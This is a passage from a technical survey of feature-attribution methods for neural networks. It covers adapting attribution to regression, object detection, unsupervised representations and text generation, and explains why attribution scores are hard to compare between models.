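| Shapley values, reference 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| First row, minus 500 each | 150 | −50 | 100 |
| First row, scaled down to a sum of 100 | 59 | 41 | 100 |

LRP has no baseline input to change, and subtracting ỹ from the network's last bias would leave its scores essentially as they were. The paper instead restructures the end of the network:

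1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden activations aⱼ.
2. Choose reference activations ãⱼ = max(0, aⱼ − t), with t set so that their weighted sum equals ỹ.
3. Replace each aⱼ with aⱼ − ãⱼ, which makes the output f(x) − ỹ.
4. Rewrite each shifted neuron as three ordinary ReLU neurons, and run LRP on the result.

In the auction, a network can compute the higher bid as ½ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ½ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ½ReLU(x₂ − x₁). The activations are 2,000, 200 and 0, and the subtraction with t = 100 leaves 100, 100 and 0. The neuron for the sum of the bids contributed 1,000 of the 1,100 units of output before the subtraction and contributes 50 of 100 after it. The neuron for the difference between the bids contributes the other 50, so it influences the explanation much more than before. This works only because LRP lacks implementation invariance, since the restructured network computes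 the same function as one with a changed bias.

The paper tested this on five data sets with 4 to 13 features, using Shapley values as the standard. Restructuring had an average error more than 22% lower than scaling the old scores. Retraining a copy of the network to predict f(x) − ỹ lowered the error by 17%. The explanations were sometimes still poor despite the improvement. On Boston house prices with a high reference value, the error after restructuring was 0.61, on a scale where random scores with the right sum have an error of 1.

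The reference also changes what a user learns. When a network predicted the age of a 96-year-old from a photograph, the scores were high all over the face with a reference of 10 years but concentrated around the eyes with a reference of 80. The researchers also retrained a network that predicts the energy of molecules, using the average energy per atom as the reference. The new heat maps distinguished single from double bonds much better, but they explain a somewhat different model, because retraining changed the network's predictions. When the researchers stretched one bond in a test molecule, the original network predicted an energy change of 1.45 electronvolts and the retrained one predicted 2.46.

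Faithfulness scores also need adapting to the task. *BEExAI* (2024), a benchmark for explanations of tabular data, points out that in regression, removing important features can raise or lower the prediction. The sign of the change therefore no longer shows whether the explanation was good, so the benchmark ranks features by the absolute value of their scores.

### Detection and segmentation: many outputs per image

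An object detector produces a long list of proposals for each image. Each proposal contains the corners of a box, a probability for every class and, in some detectors, an "objectness" score for whether the box contains any object. No single number represents a detection, since even the class probability leaves out the location. Hiding part of the image can also change which proposals appear, so there may be no fixed output to track.

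Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, replaced the missing number with a similarity score. Their method, D-RISE, works as follows:

1. Choose the detection to explain, as a box and a class.
2. Generate random masks (typically 5,000) that each hide about half of the image.
3. Run the detector on every masked image.
4. Compare each resulting proposal with the chosen detection by multiplying three numbers: the overlap of the boxes (the area they share divided by the area they cover together), the cosine similarity of the class probabilities, and the proposal's objectness.
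5. Give each mask the similarity of its best proposal as a weight, and add up the weighted masks to get the heat map.

For example, suppose the chosen detection is a cat. One masked image produces a proposal with an overlap of 0.8, a class similarity of 0.9 and an objectness of 0.9, for a product of 0.65. Another proposal has a higher overlap of 0.95 and the same objectness, but its class similarity is only 0.2, so its product is 0.17. The mask's weight is the larger product, 0.65, which is added to the importance of the pixels the mask left visible.

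Petsiuk and colleagues compared D-RISE with plain gradients and Grad-CAM, both applied to the class probability, on the YOLOv3 detector. The heat map's highest point fell inside the object's box for 97% of detections with D-RISE, 73% with gradients and 52% with Grad-CAM. D-RISE also did better when they added pixels back in order of importance (0.56 against 0.46 for gradients), but only slightly better when they removed pixels (0.044 against 0.046, where lower is better). They measured these changes with D-RISE's own similarity score, which favours a method designed to explain that score. A peak inside the box is also weak evidence of faithfulness, because detectors use an object's surroundings. In the paper's heat maps, the detector used a tap to find a sink.

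In a more direct test, the researchers retrained the detector on images with a coloured dot added at a corner of every bounding box around a fire hydrant. Moving the dot could then make the detector detect a hydrant where there was none, and D-RISE correctly highlighted the dot.

*On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) confirms the need for a new target, noting that LIME and RISE (the classification method that D-RISE extends) can run on detectors but mainly explain the class and cannot explain the location. *Towards Better Explanations for Object Detection* (2023) reduced the computation by introducing a method that needs fewer masked images than D-RISE.

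Segmentation produces even more outputs, since the network assigns a class to every pixel. A 512 × 512 image has 262,144 sets of class scores. Adding up the logits for one class over a chosen region gives methods such as integrated gradients a single number to explain. But adding makes the scores grow with the size of the region, and averaging hides the pixels at the edges, where the segmentation is most likely to be wrong. D-RISE could also be adapted by replacing the overlap of boxes with the overlap of regions, though the sum, the average and the overlap each measure a different property of the segmentation.

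### Representations learned without labels

Many networks learn from unlabelled data to turn an input into a list of numbers, called a representation, which other programs use for clustering or search. The individual numbers have no known meaning, so it is not obvious which number to explain.

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, derived a target from a variation on classification. Instead of explaining one class, a user could explain all of them and weight each by its probability. For methods whose scores add up when functions add up, such as integrated gradients and Shapley values, this is the same as explaining one weighted sum of the outputs. They applied the idea to a representation f(x) by weighting each of its numbers by its own value:

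gₓ(z) = f(x) · f(z) = Σⱼ fⱼ(x) fⱼ(z)

Here x is the fixed input to explain, and z is the copy that the attribution method varies. The method runs on gₓ without modification. Take f(z) = (2z₁, z₂) at x = (1, 3), where the representation is (2, 3). Then gₓ(z) = 4z₁ + 3z₂, and integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) assigns 4 to the first feature and 9 to the second. The scores sum to 13, the squared length of the representation. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that this equality holds for any complete, linear method, up to a constant that depends on the baseline.

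Rotating the axes of the representation doesn't change the product, which is useful because the axes are arbitrary. The scale is also arbitrary, but it affects the scores. Multiplying every number in the representation by 10 multiplies every score by 100, even though the clusters stay the same. The scores can therefore rank features within one network, but their sizes can't be compared across networks.

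### Text generation: explaining a whole answer

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes input for the next. The tokens it writes are therefore both outputs and input features. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) argues that an attribution score for such a model has no fixed meaning until the user states five things: the number to explain, what stays fixed, which output is the target, how the model generates text, and which features can receive scores.

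Nguyen tested the effect of these choices with integrated gradients on OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, using 120 factual questions and answers of up to 16 tokens. When every earlier token could receive a score, the model's own words got 29% of the total attribution, the question 25%, general instructions 10%, and formatting markers 36%. A user could wrongly conclude that the question hardly mattered. To exclude the model's own words, Nguyen gave them the same values in the baseline as in the input, which sets their scores to 0. This also changed the ranking of the remaining words, which had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the original ranking.

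The accuracy of the scores also depends on what is held fixed inside the model. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks. The router's choices can switch abruptly along the path from baseline to input, and gradients don't capture these jumps. With 200 steps, the scores differed from the change in output by a median of 47%, or 17% when the router's choices were held fixed. The ranking was still useful, since removing tokens in its order beat random orders for 91% of the generated tokens.

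An explanation of a whole answer needs a single score for the answer. The standard choice is its log-probability, which is a sum over its tokens:

log p(answer | prompt) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | prompt, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

For linear methods, the scores for the answer are then the sums of the scores for its tokens. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses this target and sums its scores in the same way, and the computation it needs grows roughly in proportion to the length of the answer.

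A sum of direct effects can still miss influence that passes through the model's reasoning. Suppose 20% of the final answer's score comes from fact A in the prompt and 80% from an earlier reasoning step, which depends equally on facts A and B. Counting only direct effects gives B a score of zero. Including the indirect paths gives A a score of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 and B a score of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) builds on existing attribution methods to trace influence along these paths. In tests that deleted whole sentences, the method improved on the direct scores in all 40 comparisons on two question-answering data sets, by 11% on average. On mathematics problems, the average gain was 16%.

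Users of commercial models often see only the output text, not its probabilities. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) introduced "scalarizers", functions that turn an output text into a number so that LIME or SHAP can explain it. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that makes small changes to the prompt, measures how far the meaning of the answer moves, and fits a linear model to the results. Because a distance has no direction, it can show that a word changed the answer but not whether the word supported it.

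These methods generate a new answer for each altered prompt. Nguyen distinguishes this from measuring how well the altered prompt predicts the original answer. Generating new answers also complicates tests of faithfulness. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) removes the sentences that an explanation ranks highest, generates new text, and checks whether it still supports the original statement. Comprehensiveness was limited for every method, because a model can write plausible text from memory after the evidence is removed. A correct explanation can therefore get a poor faithfulness score.

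### Why this token rather than that one

When a model chooses the next token, it settles grammar, topic and tone all at once, and an explanation of the token's logit mixes the evidence for all of them. A contrastive explanation separates them by explaining the difference between two logits, one for the chosen token and one for an alternative, called the foil. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, adapted three methods in this way. For occlusion, where q is the model's output for a token and x₋ᵢ is the text without word i, the score is

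Sᵢ = [q(target | x) − q(target | x₋ᵢ)] − [q(foil | x) − q(foil | x₋ᵢ)]

In Yin and Neubig's example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". The numbers below are invented, but they reproduce the pattern Yin and Neubig describe. The first three columns of numbers show how much each token's logit falls when a word is missing.

| Word | barking | crying | walking | barking, not crying | barking, not walking |
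|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.4 | 0.1 | **1.2** |
| dog | 1.2 | −0.3 | 1.0 | **1.5** | 0.2 |
| from | **3.0** | 2.9 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The word "from" explains why the model predicted "barking", because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing". "Crying" and "walking" have the same ending, so the contribution of "from" nearly cancels when either is compared with "barking". "Dog" explains why the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying", and "stop" explains why it predicted "barking" rather than "walking", since people usually ask to stop something unpleasant. The foil has the same role as the reference price in the auction.

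Yin and Neubig found that contrastive scores matched the words that determine grammatical agreement better than ordinary scores, which did not always beat random numbers. In a study with ten graduate students, contrastive explanations only slightly improved the students' accuracy in predicting GPT-2's choices, from 64.0% to 65.6% for gradient × input and from 63.1% to 64.6% for occlusion. Both results concern agreement with human expectations, which Jacovi and Goldberg would call plausibility.

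*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used AttnLRP to apply the idea to real mistakes by small language models. Four other models proposed the first wrong token in each answer, and people checked the proposals. The foil had to be a token that led the model to a correct answer when substituted for the wrong one. In one case, the prompt forbade commas, but a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote one instead of "and". The word "commas" in the prompt had a clearly negative score in a 4-billion-parameter model, meaning that it counted against the comma, but not in the smaller model. On average, masking about two of the highest-scoring tokens was enough to change the model's prediction, which is some evidence of faithfulness.

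The strict choice of foil limits where the method applies. Tan and colleagues found usable pairs for only 17.0% of failures on long tasks for AI agents, about 20% in coding and instruction following, and 40.7% in mathematics. Even with usable pairs, many of the mathematical errors remained unexplained, possibly because there is no single token where the calculation goes wrong.

*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for a foil by explaining either the whole distribution over next tokens or the model's confidence. In removal tests on six language models and two data sets, explanations of these targets outperformed established gradient methods in 10 of 12 settings.

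### One method or several

Integrated gradients is one method for every task in the narrow sense that it calculates the same integral whether the target is a logit, a price or the product of two representations. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that eight well-known methods, including occlusion, LIME and integrated gradients, all fit a simple function to the model near the input. The methods differ only in which nearby inputs they use and how they measure the error of the fit. If these choices are enough to make occlusion and LIME different methods, then changing the removal rule for a new task also creates a new method.

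Nguyen proposes evaluating each method together with its stated choices, and two results support this. Grad-CAM's success in classification did not carry over to YOLOv3, and changing which tokens were eligible reordered integrated gradients' scores on the same model and text. A method's performance on one task is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on another.

Comparing scores between tasks is harder still, because their units differ:

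| Task | Number explained | Compared with | Unit of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Logit of a class | Baseline input | Logit |
| Regression | Prediction minus ỹ | Chosen value | Euros, years and so on |
| Detection | Similarity to a chosen detection | Randomly masked images | Sum of similarities |
| Unlabelled representation | f(x) · f(z) | Baseline input | Squared length, arbitrary scale |
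| Whole answer | Log-probability | Altered prompt | Log-probability |
| Choice between tokens | Difference of two logits | Foil | Log-odds |

Dividing each score by the total removes the unit, but the resulting shares still depend on the reference. In the auction, the first bidder's share is 59% with a reference of 0 and 100% with a reference of 1,000. Even the features within one input can be on different scales. For models that take both images and text as input, *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) calibrates the scores of image and text tokens before comparing them.

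Ma and Wang (2026) warn that adapting attribution methods separately to each model or task makes the explanations less comparable. Their framework for models that analyse brain recordings, *EEG-Xplain*, uses a common interface to convert the results into maps of the same form. These maps are easier to compare by eye, but outputs such as a probability and a price still have different units.

Scores from two tasks are comparable when both can be expressed as the same contrast. A sentiment classifier with two classes and a language model asked to answer "positive" or "negative" both produce a difference of logits, which is the logarithm of the odds between the two answers. If both models are given the same review and baseline, and only the words of the review are scored, a score of 0.5 for "dull" in favour of "negative" means the same shift in log-odds in both. A score of five years from a model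 that predicts age cannot be converted to log-odds in this way.

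## Comparing attribution scores between models

Suppose an attribution method gives the third word of a review a score of 0.4 in each of two sentiment classifiers. The two scores mean the same thing only if they have the same unit, compare the review with the same baseline input, and have not been rescaled separately for each model.

### The unit of a score

Scores that satisfy completeness add up to f(x) − f(x′), so each score is part of a change in the output and has the output's unit. Sundararajan and colleagues consider completeness clearly desirable when people use the output as a number, as with a model that estimates insurance premiums. If missed payments score 40 euros in one such model and 60 in another, they account for 20 euros more in the second.

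Occlusion scores are also in units of output, though they need not add up to the total change. Raw gradients are in units of output per unit of input. If two networks compute the same function of a photograph, but one takes pixel values between 0 and 1 and the other takes values between 0 and 255, the second network's gradients are 255 times smaller.

Combining scores can also change their unit. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* explains predictions from patient records that mix single facts with long signals. It sums the scores within each signal, because averaging them would put signals on a different scale from the single facts. The same applies to language models that split words differently. If a word is one token with a score of 0.4 in one model and three tokens with scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 in another, both sums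 are 0.4, but the averages are 0.4 and 0.13.

Even with complete scores for the same features, there is a choice of output to explain. Take two classifiers with two features each. Model A has the logit 2x₁ + 2x₂ and model B has 4x₁ + 4x₂. With the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), A's logit rises from 0 to 4 and B's from 0 to 8. Both start at a probability of 0.5, and A reaches 0.982 while B reaches 0.9997. The features play identical roles, so integrated gradients and Shapley values both split each change equally:

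| Explained number | Each feature in A | Each feature in B |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2 | 4 |
| Probability | 0.241 | 0.250 |
| Share of the total | 50% | 50% |

The logit scores measure how much evidence each model takes from a feature, and they show B relying on it twice as much. The probability scores are the right ones for someone who acts on the stated probability, and they are almost equal because a probability cannot rise above 1. The shares show only how each model divides the credit among its features.

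A and B make the same decision on every input, since both logits are positive exactly when x₁ + x₂ is, but none of the rows shows this. B is just more confident. Engineers often divide a trained classifier's logits by a constant to make its predicted probabilities match its actual accuracy, and dividing B's by 2 turns it into A. So an adjustment that changes no decision can halve a logit score.

That adjustment does not change shares, but shares are unstable when positive and negative scores nearly cancel. If two features score 3 and −2.9, the total is 0.1 and their shares are 3,000% and −2,900%. A slightly different model with scores of 3 and −3.1 has a total of −0.1, which reverses the sign of both shares.

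Lelièvre and Chen (2024), in *Integrated Gradient Correlation*, chose a unit specifically to allow comparisons between models. They score a feature over a whole data set:

score of feature j = average of [ gⱼ × (y − mean of y) ] / (σ_f × σ_y)

Here gⱼ is the feature's integrated-gradients score on one example, y is the true value, and σ_f and σ_y are the standard deviations of the predictions and the true values. The normalized scores add up to the correlation between predictions and true values. Doubling a model's weights, as from A to B, doubles both gⱼ and σ_f, so the normalized scores stay the same.

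Lelièvre and Chen trained a network to predict the contrast of an image from a scan of the viewer's brain. It reached a correlation of 0.56, to which the brain's first visual area, V1, contributed positively and the next three areas negatively. They interpret the negative scores as corrections to overestimates from V1. The attribution method needs features that mean the same thing in every example, as a location in the brain does, so it is unsuitable for photographs in which a cat can appear anywhere. It also cannot score an individual word in a particular review.

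### A change in the logits that leaves every prediction the same

A and B each have a single logit, which their probability fully determines. Most classifiers have one logit zᵢ per class and convert them with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, pointed out that adding any function g(x) to all the logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. It multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(g(x)), which cancels.

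To see what this does to scores, write model A with two classes, "positive" with the logit 2x₁ + 2x₂ and "negative" with the logit 0. Now add g(x) = −2x₁ + 5x₂ to both. The logit for "positive" becomes 7x₂, and the first feature disappears from it:

| Explained number | Scores before | Scores after |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of "positive" | 2, 2 | 0, 7 |
| Logit of "positive" minus logit of "negative" | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
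| Probability of "positive" | 0.241, 0.241 | 0.241, 0.241 |

The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not determine g. Two networks could learn the same probabilities and still differ in every logit score. Implementation invariance does not prevent this, because the networks are functionally equivalent in their probabilities but not in their logits. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own", although much of the field computes heat maps from them.

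*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem on an image classifier. After the alteration, heat maps for the logits were strongly distorted, while those for the probabilities stayed the same. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) describes how the two can disagree without any tampering. The gradient of a class's probability is

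∂p_c/∂x = p_c × ( ∂z_c/∂x − Σⱼ pⱼ ∂zⱼ/∂x )

If a pixel raises every logit at the same rate K, the bracket is K − K = 0, so the pixel has no influence on the probabilities. Its logit gradient is still K, which can be any size.

Logit heat maps of ordinary networks nevertheless look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggested that this is because a classifier's logits can also act as an implicit model of what images of each class look like. The logit's gradient would then show which changes make an image more typical of its class. When they trained networks to improve this implicit model, the gradients became more structured and explanatory, and worsening it had the opposite effect. A logit score may therefore mix what makes an image a typical dog with what distinguishes it from a cat, in proportions that vary between models.

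The remedy is to explain a quantity that does not depend on g, such as the difference between two logits used in the contrastive explanations of the previous section. Another option is the log-odds of the class against all the others, log(p / (1 − p)), which does not require choosing an alternative class.

### Probability or log-odds

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) compared Shapley values measured in log-odds with Shapley values measured in probability. The study used language models that return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. These models are often nearly certain, so a large change in log-odds can be a small change in probability. For example, a fall in log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 lowers the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943.

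Choosing between probability and log-odds scores made little difference on ordinary text. Delaunay explained 100 inputs for each of six models and removed the highest-ranked words. The probability scores did better by 0.001 to 0.014 when the effect was measured in probability, and the log-odds scores did better by about 1% when it was measured in log-odds. Neither difference was statistically significant.

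The ranking of words can still change. One model gave a probability of 0.987 that a man with sudden facial droop and slurred speech needed immediate care. These were the five highest-scoring words in the note:

| Word | Score in probability | Score in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| droop | 0.105 | 1.091 |
| slurred | 0.154 | 1.071 |
| sudden | 0.128 | 1.013 |
| ambulance | 0.146 | 0.888 |
| emergency | 0.124 | 0.834 |

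The log-odds scores put the three symptoms first. The probability scores put "ambulance" second and "droop" last.

Delaunay also planted rules in the instructions, such as classifying a note as urgent if it contained either of two code words, or only if it contained both. Whether two words are redundant or work together shows in their interaction, which for an otherwise empty note is

v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

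This is negative for an either-or rule and positive for a both-words rule. Pairwise scores based on this idea identified the either-or rule in 97.5% of cases when measured in log-odds and 87.7% when measured in probability. They identified the both-words rule in 91.1% of cases with log-odds and 100% with probability. Log-odds do worse on the both-words rule because they magnify differences between tiny probabilities, so that a rise from 0.0001 to 0.001 counts about as much as a rise from 0.5 to 0.91.

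The choice of method mattered more than the choice of unit (probability or log-odds). With two redundant code words, 64% of occlusion's top-ranked words were correct, compared with 97% to 99% for Shapley values in either unit. When one model is nearly certain and the other is less so, log-odds avoid the compression of probabilities near 1, provided neither model's probability approaches 0 when features are hidden.

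### What rescaled heat maps hide

Software usually rescales a heat map before displaying it, so that the lowest score becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Here are four models' scores for the same three features:

| Model | Original scores | Rescaled scores |
|---|---|---|
| C | 4, 2, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0 |
| D | 0.04, 0.02, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0 |
| E | 3, 1, −1 | 1, 0.5, 0 |
| F | −1, −2, −3 | 1, 0.5, 0 |

The rescaled maps are identical, even though model D hardly responds to the features and in model F every feature counts against the class, including the one that appears brightest.

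Rescaling also makes each score depend on the rest of the map. Suppose a word scores 0.4 in two models, but scores range from 0 to 1 in the first and from 0 to 4 in the second. After rescaling, the word appears as 0.4 in the first map and 0.1 in the second. Some programs cap the highest 1% of scores before rescaling, which reduces the influence of a single extreme score, but the scores still lose their original unit. Dividing both maps by the same number would keep them comparable if the original scores have the same unit.

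### One baseline, two starting points

Two models can respond differently to the same baseline input. Suppose two bird classifiers both give a photograph a logit difference of 3 in favour of "owl" over "duck". For a black image, the first gives 0 and the second gives 2, because it has learned to associate darkness with owls. With a black baseline, the first model's scores add up to 3 and the second model's to 1. The second model's scores are lower because its output for the black image is higher, which the heat maps don't show.

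In text, a missing word is usually replaced with a mask marker. This marker appears constantly in the training data of models that learn to fill in masked words. Delaunay deleted words instead, noting that the marker never appears in the training data of models trained only to predict the next word. The encodings that Kindermans and colleagues tested have the opposite problem, because the same numbers represented different images.

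The number of classes also affects the scores. Suppose a classifier with 10 classes and another with 1,000 each give every class the same probability on a blank image, and both give "cat" a probability of 0.9 on a photograph. The log-odds of "cat" start at −2.2 in the first and −6.9 in the second, and end at 2.2 in both. The pixel scores therefore add up to 4.4 in the first model and 9.1 in the second. Explaining the log-odds of "cat" against "dog" removes this difference, because they start at 0 in both models.

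Sundararajan and colleagues recommend choosing a baseline whose output is near zero. When comparing two models, it is just as important that both give the baseline the same output. If they don't, averaging over baselines drawn from the data, as Lelièvre and Chen do, can help. The scores then add up to the difference between a prediction and the model's average prediction, and this average is similar for two models trained on the same task. If the averages differ, publishing both models' baseline outputs next to the scores at least shows readers what each model's scores are measured from.

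### Testing methods on models with a known difference

Attribution scores in the same units could still fail to reflect how two models differ. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) tests for this using models whose reliance on an object is known to differ. Yang and Kim pasted cut-outs of 10 kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, into photographs of 10 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Every kind of object appeared in every kind of scene, giving 100,000 images in total. They trained one network to name the object and another, with the same architecture, to name the scene.

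Yang and Kim then checked that the networks had learned to use different parts of the image:

| Test images | Accuracy of object network | Accuracy of scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object and scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on grey background | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

A good attribution method should therefore give the object's pixels higher scores in the object network. The model contrast score is the average score of those pixels in the object network minus their average in the scene network. Grad-CAM had the highest contrast of the attribution methods. Only TCAV, which scores whole concepts such as "dog" instead of pixels, did better.

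A finer version of the test used ten scene networks. The first was trained on images in which a dog appeared in every bamboo forest and in no other scene, so the dog was a useful clue. Each later network was trained with the dog in one more type of scene, until it appeared in all of them and carried no information about the scene. Removing the dog from bamboo forests lowered the first network's accuracy from 97% to 78%, but the last network's only from 95% to 93%. Grad-CAM's scores for the dog closely followed this decline in the dog's effect. The other attribution methods' scores changed much less, and guided backpropagation outlined the dog clearly for every network.

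These results support Grad-CAM less strongly than the ranking suggests. Yang and Kim discarded negative scores and rescaled every map to the range 0 to 1, so the test compares how bright the object is relative to the rest of each map. The test also puts methods that produce a few bright pixels on a dark background at a disadvantage. If a smooth map averages 0.6 on the object in one network and 0.2 in the other, the contrast is 0.4. A sparse map with averages of 0.06 and 0.02 has the same threefold ratio but a contrast of only 0.04. However, Yang and Kim also calculated the correlation between each method's contrasts and the falls in accuracy. This correlation does not depend on scale, and Grad-CAM again did best among the attribution methods.

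Plain gradients, which had a low model contrast, did better in another of the researchers' tests. The researchers added dog-like pixels to an image and adjusted them until the network's logits hardly changed. In over 80% of images, most methods wrongly gave the region much higher scores than before. Grad-CAM and plain gradients were the exceptions. Methods that multiply by the input, such as integrated gradients, are especially prone to this error because the added pixels are part of the score.

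Later studies control reliance in other ways. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, the 2023 study with the disconnected image regions, guarantees that some pixels cannot affect the output, whereas Yang and Kim had to infer reliance from accuracy. Delaunay controls reliance in text by planting rules, and checked that the model had followed the rule before explaining a decision. This check is necessary because the smallest model followed almost none of the rules and most of the larger ones followed about 95%.

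Without such control, a difference between two models' heat maps is hard to interpret. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify electrocardiograms, trained models on the same data and task with different random starting points. All were accurate, but the average correlation between their attribution maps was only 0.52. The study cites implementation invariance as a reason to expect more agreement, but that property applies only to functionally equivalent networks, and accurate networks need not be equivalent. The maps may differ because the networks rely on different parts of the heartbeat, because the attribution methods are noisy, or for both reasons.

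### Completeness against local sensitivity

Completeness makes scores comparable in size, but users often also expect a score to show how the output responds to small changes in the input. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) proved in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* that no heat map over the input can satisfy both requirements in general.

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its input space divides into regions in each of which it computes w·x + b with fixed w and b. "Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization" defines a local requirement, weak dependence, under which the scores stay the same throughout a region. Its version of completeness requires only that one can recover the output from the scores and the input. These requirements conflict because, with D features, a region has D weights and one constant, but a heat map has only D numbers.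 In one dimension, a single score would have to record both w and b.

Their example is a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives these scores:

| Input | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 3, 1 | 2.5, 3.5 | 6 |
| (2, 2) | 3, 1 | 4, 4 | 8 |
| (4, 4) | 3, 1 | 10, 6 | 16 |

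All three inputs lie in the same region, where the output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂. The complete scores are higher for x₂ at the first input, equal at the second, and higher for x₁ at the third, because they include the stretch of the path where x₂ mattered more. Srinivas and Fleuret call this counter-intuitive. The scores still accurately describe how the output rose from its baseline value, but they do not measure local sensitivity.

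Their solution is to give scores to the network's biases as well as to its inputs. For a ReLU network,

f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σₖ bₖ ∂f/∂bₖ

where the bₖ are the biases. These scores, called full-gradients, add up to the output and are derived from quantities that stay constant within a region. In the saturated network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the input gets 0 and the outer constant gets the full 1.

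This solution has a drawback for comparing models because, as with other scores for hidden neurons, only the total for the biases is independent of how the network was built. FullGrad, the heat-map version, also rescales the absolute scores of every feature map to the range 0 to 1 before adding them up, so a network can have higher scores simply because it has more feature maps.

### When equal scores allow opposite behaviour

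Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and Shapley values, can do no better than random guessing on some questions about a model's behaviour. A method is linear if its scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of its scores for each model.

One feature is enough to show the idea. These three functions all equal 0 at the baseline x′ = 0 and 1 at the input x = 1, so any complete method gives the feature a score of 1:

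| Function | Score | Slope at x = 1 | Output at x = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 2x − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 3x − 4 ReLU(x − 0.5) | 1 | −1 | 0.9 |

Suppose someone uses the score to guess whether a small increase in x would raise or lower the output. The first and last functions have the same score, so the person must guess "raise" with the same probability q for both. The guess is right with probability q on the first function and 1 − q on the last, so the average success rate over the two is 1/2, the same as for someone who never saw the score.

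Linearity extends the argument to many features. If a model adds up a separate function of each feature, one can change the shape of a single function, as in the table, without changing any score. Two sentiment classifiers can therefore both give the third word an attribution score of 0.4, in the same unit and with the same baseline, even though making the word slightly stronger would move their outputs in opposite directions.

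The result holds only if the class of possible models is rich enough to include such bends, as neural networks easily are. If the model were known to be linear, a score of 1 over a distance of 1 would fix the slope at 1. There must also be room for the bend between the baseline and the neighbourhood in question. The score in this example is exactly right for a question about the entire step from 0 to 1. The theorem establishes what can happen, and a trained network may bend less than the functions in the proof.

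Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to three common uses of attribution: describing how a model behaves near an input, finding features it should not rely on, and advising people how to get a different decision. They recommend defining the task precisely and then evaluating the model directly, which can work better than complex attribution methods. Evaluating the three functions in the table at one more point, x = 1.1, is enough to tell them apart.

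Integrated gradients satisfies completeness and linearity, and the theorem limits what a reader can infer from its scores. Sarpong and Commey's summary, that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, is therefore not quite accurate.

One response is to give up completeness, which *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls overly restrictive. The paper keeps only linearity. It starts from very simple functions, whose explanation is hardly in doubt, and adds up the scores of these simple parts to get the scores for a full model. Without completeness, however, the scores lose their guaranteed link to the size of the output change, which was the reason for comparing them between models.

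*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that dropping completeness is enough. It examines whether explaining a model's prediction on one input narrows down its possible predictions on other inputs more than the prediction alone does. Even the gradient does not if the model could be any differentiable function, and neither do Shapley values if it could be a decision tree of any depth. Both become informative for simpler models, such as trees of limited depth and functions with small gradients and little curvature.

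An example with bounded curvature shows why simplicity helps. Suppose a function has the value 1 and the slope 1 at x = 1, and its slope changes by at most 0.1 per unit of x. At x = 2 its value must then lie between 1.95 and 2.05. Without the bound, it could have any value. Günther and colleagues therefore suggest supplementing explanations with information about how stable the model is. Equal scores for two models are better evidence of how the models behave on nearby inputs when both are known to be smooth. Otherwise, it is safer to make the change of interest, such as replacing the third word with a stronger one, and compare how much each model's output changes.

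## Entropy measures designed to be comparable across networks

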